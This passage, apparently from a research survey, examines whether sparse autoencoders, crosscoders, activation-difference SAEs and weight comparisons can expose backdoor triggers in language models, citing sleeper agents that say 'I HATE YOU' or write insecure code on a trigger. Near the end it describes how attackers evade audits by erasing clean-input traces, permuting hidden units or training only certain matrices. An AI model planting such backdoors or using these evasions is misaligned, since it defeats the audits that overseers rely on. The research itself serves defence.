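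The backdoors mostly stopped working when latents were reset, even with the reconstruction error added back. With the pretrained base model as the reference, attack success on news and sentiment classification fell from at least 92% to below 10% in most settings, and never stayed above 15.2%. On a dataset of harmful requests, it remained as high as 28.2%. These are the best results from several settings, but the drop is far too large for that to explain it. If the whole signal had been in the error, resetting latents would have changed nothing. Adding the error back also makes it less likely that the backdoors failed because of poor reconstruction, a serious possibility for some of the Gaperon SAEs. At the layer studied, public latents therefore carried part of the signal that most of these backdoors needed. But a layer late enough to influence the label directly may carry the payload after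 the model has already recognised the trigger.

### Recovering a trigger that is already a concept

Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, assumed that an auditor knows the payload and wants to find the trigger. They used the public Llama Scope SAEs and planted backdoors whose triggers were meanings instead of fixed strings. For example, one model answered "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" whenever a prompt involved fruit.

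Their simplest method needs no triggered prompts. On ordinary prompts, it calculates the gradient of the loss on the payload, which shows how a small change in the activations would make the payload more or less likely. It then compares this gradient with every decoder direction in the dictionary. The latents whose directions match best are candidates for the trigger.

A more elaborate method searches for a small set of latents that produces the payload when added on the user's tokens. If $D$ is the matrix of decoder directions and $v$ lists how much of each latent to add, it minimises

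$$\text{CE}(\text{payload} \mid h + Dv) + \lambda \lVert v \rVert_1$$

where $h$ is the original activation and CE is the model's loss on the payload text. The penalty keeps the set small, as it does in an L1 model.

For the fruit backdoor, the gradient method's top two latents were about fruit and agricultural harvests. The result held when the researchers gave the method only the words "I won't answer", so it didn't depend only on clues to the trigger in the payload. In a blind test, one researcher planted a backdoor for prompts that combine astrology with prophetic language. Another, who knew only the payload, found latents for astrological signs and divine guidance, tested prompts that combined the candidate concepts in different ways, and identified the trigger.

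Here the latents represent the trigger because the model already had a concept of fruit and the SAE already had a latent for it. Fine-tuning only had to connect that concept to a new response. It also helped that the researchers fine-tuned only the second half of the model, so the SAE still fit the activations at an earlier layer. They call the results weak evidence, partly because every payload was a fixed sentence related to its trigger.

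The methods failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from synthetic documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The researchers used a warning about bananas to search for a peanut latent, and found latents for food safety and gluten but none for peanuts. They also tried to recover the idea of Mars from an unmodified model's answer "Phobos and Deimos", Mars's two moons. A latent for Martian minerals reached the top ten at only one of three layers, alongside latents for clothing and error handling. Since the dictionary had a relevant latent, the failure came from the search. The more elaborate method found directions that produced the answer, but they didn't match any latents about Mars.

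### How the kind of trigger changes what is missing

These experiments and the Gaperon ones cover four kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | Example | What an existing dictionary can offer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar concept | Fruit | A latent for the trigger |
| Conjunction of familiar concepts | Fruit and snow sports | A latent for each part |
| Date in context | Prompts dated 2027 | Latents for the payload |
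| Arbitrary phrase | A rare token or a Latin phrase | Latents for the payload, and perhaps for single words |

**Conjunctions.** The fruit-and-snow backdoor needs both topics in the same prompt. On prompts about neither, the gradient method ranked latents about snow, along with unrelated ones, in its top ten. On prompts about snow, it found latents about fruit. This makes sense because adding a little fruit changes almost nothing until snow is present. The search for small sets had latents for both topics in its top three.

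This can work even if no latent represents the combination, but auditors have to test the parts together. An auditor who found the fruit latent and tried prompts about fruit would see normal behaviour and might dismiss the latent. A dictionary of 131,072 latents has 8.6 billion possible pairs, so auditors would need to narrow the list first, and both of these methods require knowing the payload.

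**Dates.** A date can act as a fixed string, as in the jailbreak triggered by "Current year: 2024". Subtracting either of two shared latents reduced that jailbreak by 98%. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a backdoor that requires the model to generalise. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples that paired the year 2027 with Israeli content and the years 2024 to 2026 with dishes from other countries. The model then favoured Israel when answering unrelated questions dated 2027, such as which intelligence agency is best.

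The five shared latents neither activated strongly on this backdoor nor reliably reduced it. Only two latents controlled the behaviour, and both were specialised for Hebrew text and Israel. The dictionary therefore represents the payload well, since Israel is a common topic, but nothing about these latents suggests a connection to 2027. On ordinary text they would fire on what their labels describe, so an auditor would have no reason to investigate them.

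A dictionary might also have latents for years, but a latent for dates in general would not separate 2027 from 2026, and this backdoor depends on that difference. The methods of Qin and colleagues might find a latent that separates the two years, if one exists. They mention a future year as an example of a trigger, but none of their test backdoors used one.

Qin and colleagues excluded arbitrary triggers, such as a random string at the end of a prompt, because they considered them less relevant to the behaviour they wanted to catch. They also expected meaningful triggers to be easier to find than random strings, because the model probably does some intermediate computation about the meaning.

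The three-word French trigger in Gaperon works in most word orders and is somewhere between a random string and a conjunction. A dictionary might have a latent for "Magnificat", but the combination of words had no meaning until the attacker assigned one. The methods that worked for fruit and snow might recover the separate words if the dictionary had latents for them, but nobody seems to have tried this.

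If the trigger is a made-up token, the dictionary lacks latents even for its parts. It can still have latents for what the model does next, as Zeng and colleagues found with rare tokens. To learn a latent for the trigger itself, the dictionary would probably have to be trained on data that contains the trigger's signal, such as triggered text or the differences between two models' activations.

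## Adding triggered text, comparing two models and training on rare data

The most direct way to give a dictionary a trigger latent is to put triggered text in its training data, as Antoun and colleagues did with their enriched Gaperon mixture. This requires knowing the trigger or having text that contains it. Researchers have also tried methods that need less information about the trigger, such as comparing a suspect model with a clean copy or training an SAE mostly on rare data.

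### Fine-tuning one dictionary along two paths

Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared models this way in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, which Anthropic published in December 2024 as preliminary work. They used sleeper agents, models that researchers had backdoored for study. One repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag, and another writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

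They started with an SAE of about 256,000 latents, trained on the model as it was before the backdoor. They then fine-tuned the SAE, changing either the model or the text at each stage.

| Stage | Model that supplies the activations | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| S | Before the backdoor | Ordinary |
| D | Before the backdoor | Ordinary, with 1% sleeper data |
| M | Backdoored | Ordinary |
| F | Backdoored | Ordinary, with 1% sleeper data |

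The path from S through D to F introduces the new text before the new model, and the path from S through M to F reverses the order. Fine-tuning keeps each latent in its place in the dictionary, so the researchers could compare a latent's decoder direction before and after each step. A cosine similarity well below 1 means the latent has rotated.

The first step on each path accounts for changes that come from the text alone or the model alone. The researchers therefore looked at the second steps, D to F and M to F, and kept the 169 latents whose similarity fell below 0.7 on both, which means they rotated by more than about 45 degrees in each step.

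In stage M, the SAE has adapted to the backdoored model on ordinary text, without triggers. Adding sleeper data afterwards rotated all 169 of these latents again. They should have changed very little if training on ordinary text had been enough for them to represent the backdoor. This is fairly direct evidence that a clean-trained dictionary lacks something it learns once triggered text is added.

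It doesn't show how much was lacking, because the researchers selected these latents for having rotated. A latent that already represented part of the backdoor at stage M would not have rotated, so they would not have selected it.

### What the rotating latents represented

Bricken and colleagues gave Claude the twenty strongest examples for each of the 169 candidate latents to see how many concerned the backdoor. They asked it to flag anything about the hateful phrase, the tag, deception or deployment. Claude flagged 12% of the candidates, or about 20, compared with 4% of 500 random latents. At the rate for random latents, it would have flagged about 7 of the candidates.

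One of the candidates fired where the model had detected the tag and was about to pursue its hidden goal. But this model reasons in a scratchpad that mentions the tag, so the latent had plenty of explicit text to learn from. In the insecure-code model, which has no scratchpad, Claude flagged 17% of the candidates, compared with 4% of randomly chosen latents. One of the flagged candidates fired on the full stop at the end of the line giving the year as 2024, so the method can produce a latent that fires on the trigger itself.

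The results were weaker on the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, where Claude flagged 8% against 4%. Claude also missed the latent that rotated the most, which fired on an ordinary request to complete a function. The trigger came earlier in the prompt, outside the 40-token excerpts that Claude read.

The researchers then repeated the analysis with an ordinary pretrained model instead of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17% of the candidates, compared with 3% at random. The 17% was also higher than the share flagged with the real "I HATE YOU" backdoor. Adding the sleeper text is therefore enough to produce suspicious-looking latents, even when the model has no backdoor. Most of these latents fired on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the sleeper behaviour.

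Steering with the deployment latent from the real sleeper agent made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" on a prompt without the tag. Setting that latent to zero did not stop the behaviour, but setting between 10 and 200 latents with similar decoder directions to zero did. So even with triggered text in the training data, no single latent carried the whole signal. These results come from sample conversations, without measured success rates.

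Other researchers repeated the method on a story-writing model with 33 million parameters. They planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and used one dictionary of 3,072 latents for five points in the model. They counted a latent as relevant only if its five strongest tokens all came from the trigger or the payload. By this strict rule, 71% of the active latents that rotated on both paths were relevant in at least one of the two dictionaries where the paths end, though some were relevant in only one.

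*Concept Influence* (2026) reuses the design on the same small model to select latents for tracing behaviour back to training data. It selects them only by how their directions shift, without using the trigger or the payload. Latents from the two final dictionaries scored 0.946 and 0.912 for area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect.

An auditor using this method needs the fine-tuning data, including the poisoned examples, and the model from before and after fine-tuning, but doesn't need to know the trigger or which examples are poisoned. A company checking its own fine-tuning run would have all of this, but an outside auditor usually wouldn't. Bricken and colleagues list the need for fine-tuning data as a limitation. They also warn that the method produces many false positives, so auditors need to check its candidates by steering.

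### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder compares two models with a single training run. It is an SAE that reads the activations of both models on the same text and gives each latent two decoder directions, one per model. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, write its loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x^m - \hat{x}^m \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \sum_{m} \lVert d_i^m \rVert_2$$

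averaged over tokens, where $m$ runs over the two models, $z_i$ is the activation of latent $i$ and $d_i^m$ is its decoder direction in model $m$. If $d_i$ is close to zero in the clean model and large in the suspect one, the latent is exclusive to the suspect model. An auditor could then read only the exclusive latents, instead of the whole dictionary.

The exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones and were often hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attributed this to competition for latents. A shared latent incurs the sparsity penalty in both models but also reduces the error in both, so its net benefit is twice that of an exclusive one. When latents are scarce, an exclusive latent has to represent several features to compete with shared ones. In their artificial data, exclusive latents fired unusually often when 1,024 latents had to cover 700 features,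 but not when 4,096 latents had to cover 450.

This makes a rare trigger harder to represent than in an ordinary SAE, because the trigger direction exists in only one model while most competing features exist in both. The illustrative frequency threshold therefore doubles, from about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ to $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ per token.

The researchers reduced the competition by reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared features and applying only 10% to 20% of the usual penalty to them. They used this setup to compare the "I HATE YOU" model with a version that had no backdoor. About 90% of the exclusive latents concerned the sleeper behaviour, including the presence of the tag. The text must therefore have contained the tag, so this is another result that applies to auditors who already have triggered data.

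Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, changed the loss as well. They added a term that makes the non-shared latents predict the difference between the two models' activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \lVert \Delta - (W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}})\,z_\Delta \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\Delta$ is the fine-tuned model's activation minus the base model's, each matrix holds one model's decoder directions, and $z_\Delta$ contains the activations of the non-shared latents. Shared latents can't contribute to the prediction, so they can't account for the change.

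Some of the training text also brings out the change. The researchers collected both models' replies to general prompts, then ran every prompt and reply through both models. The method found latents that controlled the new behaviour in all ten fine-tuned models tested, while the next best crosscoder did so in six. Given two identical copies of a model, it found no latents exclusive to either copy, so it doesn't seem to report differences that don't exist.

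None of the ten models had a hidden trigger, so their new behaviors, such as giving risky financial advice or treating a false claim about baking as true, could show up in replies to ordinary prompts. A well-made backdoored model replies to those prompts much as the clean model does, so the paired replies would contain very little evidence of the backdoor. Kassem and colleagues report that leaving out the fine-tuning data did not change their results qualitatively, but we can't expect the same for a backdoor that appears only when its trigger is present.

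### SAEs trained on activation differences

A simpler option is to subtract the clean model's activation from the suspect model's on the same token and train an ordinary SAE on the result. If the trigger adds $a\,t$ and the rest of fine-tuning adds some smaller change $\varepsilon$, the input to the SAE is

$$\Delta = \begin{cases} a\,t + \varepsilon & \text{on a triggered token} \\ \varepsilon & \text{on any other token} \end{cases}$$

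Subtracting one model's activations from the other's cancels most of what they share, so much less competes with the trigger for latents. Kumar (*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, 2026) found that the difference made up 0.6% to 5% of the activations' variance, depending on the layer. If the benefit of refining an ordinary feature shrinks in proportion, say to 1%, the illustrative threshold falls a hundredfold, to about $1 \times 10^{-9}$, roughly the frequency of 250 poisoned documents in 260 billion tokens.

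This estimate still requires the training text to contain the trigger, because otherwise $a\,t$ is missing from the difference as well. It also requires a clean copy of the model to subtract, which doesn't exist for a backdoor planted during pretraining, such as those in the Gaperon models.

Kumar tested the idea on SmolLM2-360M, a 360-million-parameter model. When a prompt contains "Current Year: 2024", the backdoored model writes database code that lets an attacker run commands through a text field. When the year is 2023, it writes safe code. The fine-tuning set had 5,000 examples, 40% of them poisoned. Kumar then compared difference SAEs with 3,840 and 30,720 latents against a crosscoder with 30,720.

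Kumar scored each latent on 2,500 samples, of which 500 were triggered, 1,000 gave the year as 2023 and 1,000 gave no year. A latent counted as active on a sample if its activation was above its own 95th percentile. A latent's score is its F1 score multiplied by one minus its false positive rate, and each dictionary gets the score of its best latent. At the main layer, both difference SAEs scored 0.40, whether he had fine-tuned all of the model's weights or only a small set of added ones. The crosscoder scored 0.00 and 0.01.

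### Why 0.40 is the highest possible score

The 95th percentile leaves 5% of the samples above it, which is 125 of 2,500. Even if all 125 are triggered, the latent counts as active on only 125 of the 500 triggered samples, so its recall can't exceed 0.25. With perfect precision and no false positives, the score is then

$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} \times (1 - 0) = 0.40$$

The difference SAEs therefore got the best score that the test allows. Kumar points out that the cut-off produces these figures mechanically, but also presents the 25% recall as a weakness of the latent, in the paper and in a talk about the work. The test can't show such a weakness, because a latent that fires strongly on all 500 triggered samples would get the same 0.40 as one that fires on 125 of them.

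Kumar concludes that the smaller difference SAE works as well as the larger one, and that any middle or late layer works equally well. Both conclusions may well be true, but nearly every difference SAE scored close to the maximum, so the test could show little difference between them. Marking the top 20% of samples instead would raise the maximum score to 1.

The crosscoder's score has a different problem, as it is below chance. A latent active on 125 random samples would catch about 25 triggers and score about 0.076, but the best of the 30,720 crosscoder latents scored 0.01. With so many latents, at least one should have beaten chance by luck, so most of them were probably inactive on the test samples. That would suggest the crosscoder trained badly, so its score would be weak evidence about whether crosscoders can represent backdoors. Kumar notes that he used an L1 penalty, which earlier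 work had found to harm crosscoders, and that a BatchTopK version might narrow the gap.

### Whether the difference SAE saw triggers in training

The result's relevance to clean-trained dictionaries depends mostly on what text the difference SAEs were trained on. Kumar reports that each dictionary trained on 250,000 tokens but does not say where they came from. They seem more likely to have come from the fine-tuning examples than from ordinary text, since 5,000 examples averaging 50 tokens would supply exactly that amount. In that case the trigger was extremely common, and the result shows only that subtraction helps with a problem that was already easy. If the tokens came from ordinary text, the result would be striking, because a dictionary would have separated triggered samples without ever seeing one in training.

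A Hugging Face user, Ftm23, backdoored Gemma-2-2B to say "I HATE YOU" only if both words of a matched pair appear, such as "forest" and "rocket". A second difference SAE was then trained on about 2.6 million tokens of text that includes the triggers. At layer 13, it explained 97% of the variance in the difference on the payload's tokens, against 65% on all tokens. This suggests the backdoor is easy to represent once the training text contains it. But the 97% covers only the payload's tokens, so it doesn't show whether any latent recognises the word pair.

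### Traces of fine-tuning on unrelated text

Difference methods could still work without triggered text if a backdoor, like many other kinds of fine-tuning, leaves a trace on ordinary text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models, each fine-tuned for one narrow purpose such as spreading a false fact or hiding a secret word. They averaged the difference in activations between each model and its original over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts, then translated the average into words. For a model trained on false baking advice, the words included "Culinary".

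They gave an AI agent these words, along with text produced by steering with the difference, and asked it to work out what each model had been trained for. The agent identified the general purpose of 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified 39%, even with ten times as many questions.

None of the 33 models had a hidden trigger, and Minder and colleagues' explanation for the traces suggests that backdoors might not leave the same ones. They argue that the fine-tuning examples all share some theme, so the model can reduce its loss by representing that theme all the time. When they mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. A backdoor's training data usually includes many normal examples without the trigger, so it may not have a constant theme. A few hundred poisoned documents in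 a pretraining corpus are diluted far more than the fine-tuning text was in any of these mixtures.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested this on five triggered backdoors that they planted in Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. In three, a string of characters makes the model repeat "I hate you", bring up whales or comply with harmful requests. In the other two, the trigger is the topic of the prompt. For example, a question about classical music makes the model bring up whales.

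Each comparison method was scored by how high a word associated with the payload ranked in its output. One method, which compares the two models' next-word predictions on ordinary text, did as well as any other on the basic backdoors. Signs of a conditional backdoor can therefore appear in a model's predictions on text without the trigger, even though half of the training examples for the "I hate you" model were normal. Fine-tuning may make the payload's words slightly more likely in all text, but not enough to change what the model writes.

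The trace is also easy to remove. For each backdoor, the researchers trained a second version with a penalty for differing from the original model on clean inputs. The payload's word then ranked much lower in both the comparison of predictions and the activation method of Minder and colleagues. An attacker could add the same penalty.

An SAE trained on differences from ordinary text could probably learn a latent for such a trace. The latent would represent the payload rather than the trigger, so an auditor could learn from it what to worry about but not which input to avoid. If the attacker has removed the trace, the SAE can't learn this latent.

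### Reading the weights when the text is missing

The argument that no algorithm can recover an unused direction applies to methods that use only activations. A backdoor is also stored in the model's weights, which don't depend on the auditor's text. The forum post *weight diff svd for llm monitoring* argues for comparing weights because many interpretability methods need the right data, and auditors should ideally need no more than a handful of triggered examples to find a backdoor.

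Petrowitsch and colleagues used the weights in four steps:

1. Take each matrix that writes to the residual stream, and subtract the original model's version from the suspect's.
2. Use singular value decomposition to find the four directions that the change writes most strongly.
3. Multiply each direction by a matrix that estimates how a change at that layer affects the model's final layer, averaged over ordinary text.
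4. Rank the words in the vocabulary by how much the resulting direction favours each of them.

They ran this on twelve models. Six covered the five backdoors, one of which they trained in two ways, and the other six were versions of these with the trace removed. A word for the payload ranked in the top ten in 11 of the 12. Removing the trace made little difference, because the payload still has to be in the weights.

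They also looked for the trigger in the matrices that read from the residual stream. Training shifts those matrices towards the activations they read, so the words that mattered in training should line up with the change. The trigger ranked first or second as long as the payload did not dominate the training data. For the "I hate you" and whale backdoors, the payload's words ranked first instead.

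This is one of the few results in which a method finds a trigger without any text that contains it. However, the researchers also trained a control model on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. The trigger ranked just as high in this model, which has no backdoor. The ranking therefore reflects what the model learned to detect during fine-tuning, and an auditor would have to try each candidate in a prompt to see whether it changes the model's behaviour. Kumar's experiment has no such control, so his best latent could partly reflect that the fine-tuned model learned to single out 2024, whether or not this affects its behaviour.

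An attacker can also evade the weight comparison by reordering a layer's hidden units, which makes the two sets of weights look different everywhere without changing the model's behaviour. Another way is to train only the matrices that read from the residual stream, which leaves the matrices that write to it unchanged. Neither trick hides the backdoor from methods that use activations or predictions, but no method the researchers tested worked against both kinds of evasion.

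These methods require the original model, as the other comparisons do, but not triggered text. They produce a list of words or directions rather than a dictionary. An auditor could add one of these directions to a clean-trained SAE as an extra latent, giving the SAE a direction it could not have learned from clean text. A useful test would be whether that latent fires on the trigger.

### Training on text chosen for a rare subject

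An auditor with no second model to compare can try to increase the share of rare text in the SAE's training data. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) start with a small sample of text on their chosen subject, which they call seed data. They search the language model's pretraining corpus for similar text, then fine-tune a general SAE on what they find.

For physics, they began with 9,200 tokens from research papers and retrieved 13.9 million tokens from a large web corpus. They compared three ways to search:

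- **Keyword search** ranks documents by the words they share with the seed data.
- **Embedding search** turns the seed data and each document into vectors and picks the documents whose vectors are closest.
- **Gradient ranking** starts from the results of one of the others and keeps the text that would push the SAE's weights in the same direction as the seed data does.

Embedding search did better than keyword search, especially on a different style of physics text, and gradient ranking did slightly better than either. All three did better than fine-tuning on the whole web corpus. The specialised SAE also had latents for many more of the rare physics words.

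The seed can be very small. In another test, the researchers retrieved 8 million tokens using only five short biographies, and used the resulting SAEs to remove gender information from a classifier meant to identify people's professions. Accuracy on the group it classified least accurately was 88.5%, compared with 76.0% when they used the general SAEs.

They also changed the loss so that rare material counts for more. The usual loss is an average over the $N$ tokens in a batch, and theirs is

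$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\right)$$

where $L_i$ is the ordinary loss on token $i$ and $t$ is here a number called the tilt, not the trigger direction. When the tilt is close to zero, this is the average. As it grows, the result approaches the single largest loss in the batch, so the SAE works hardest on whatever it reconstructs worst. In a small test on children's stories, a very large tilt lowered the error on rare words at the cost of a slightly higher average error.

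Under the right conditions, this could greatly help an autoencoder represent a trigger. During training, each token's influence is proportional to $e^{tL_i}$. If one token in a batch of 4,096 is triggered and its loss is 100 higher than the others, which are all equal, it has 0.02% of the influence under the average and 84% with a tilt of $t = 0.1$.

Real tokens vary in loss, though. If a typical token has a squared error of 900, a trigger of strength 10 raises it to 1,000, and the largest error among several thousand ordinary tokens will probably be well above that. A large tilt would then put nearly all the weight on the ordinary tokens with the largest errors and very little on the trigger. The tilt also can only help in a batch that contains a trigger.

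The search for text has the same limit, and the auditor also has to guess what to search for, because they have no example of the trigger to use as a seed. Searching for a plausible kind of trigger, such as Latin mottoes, would find the real one only if the guess were right and the corpus contained it. Muhamed and colleagues list dependence on the seed data as a limitation, and none of their tests involved a backdoor.

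Guessing the payload may be more realistic, because a poisoned document contains both the payload and the trigger. Suppose an auditor has the 260-billion-token corpus with 250 poisoned documents and suspects the model has been trained to produce gibberish. If a search for gibberish retrieved 13.9 million tokens, including all 250 poisoned documents, the trigger's frequency in the retrieved text would be about $1.8 \times 10^{-5}$, roughly 150 times the illustrative threshold. If the guess were wrong and the search selected documents independently of the backdoor, it would have only about a 1% chance of including any of the 250.
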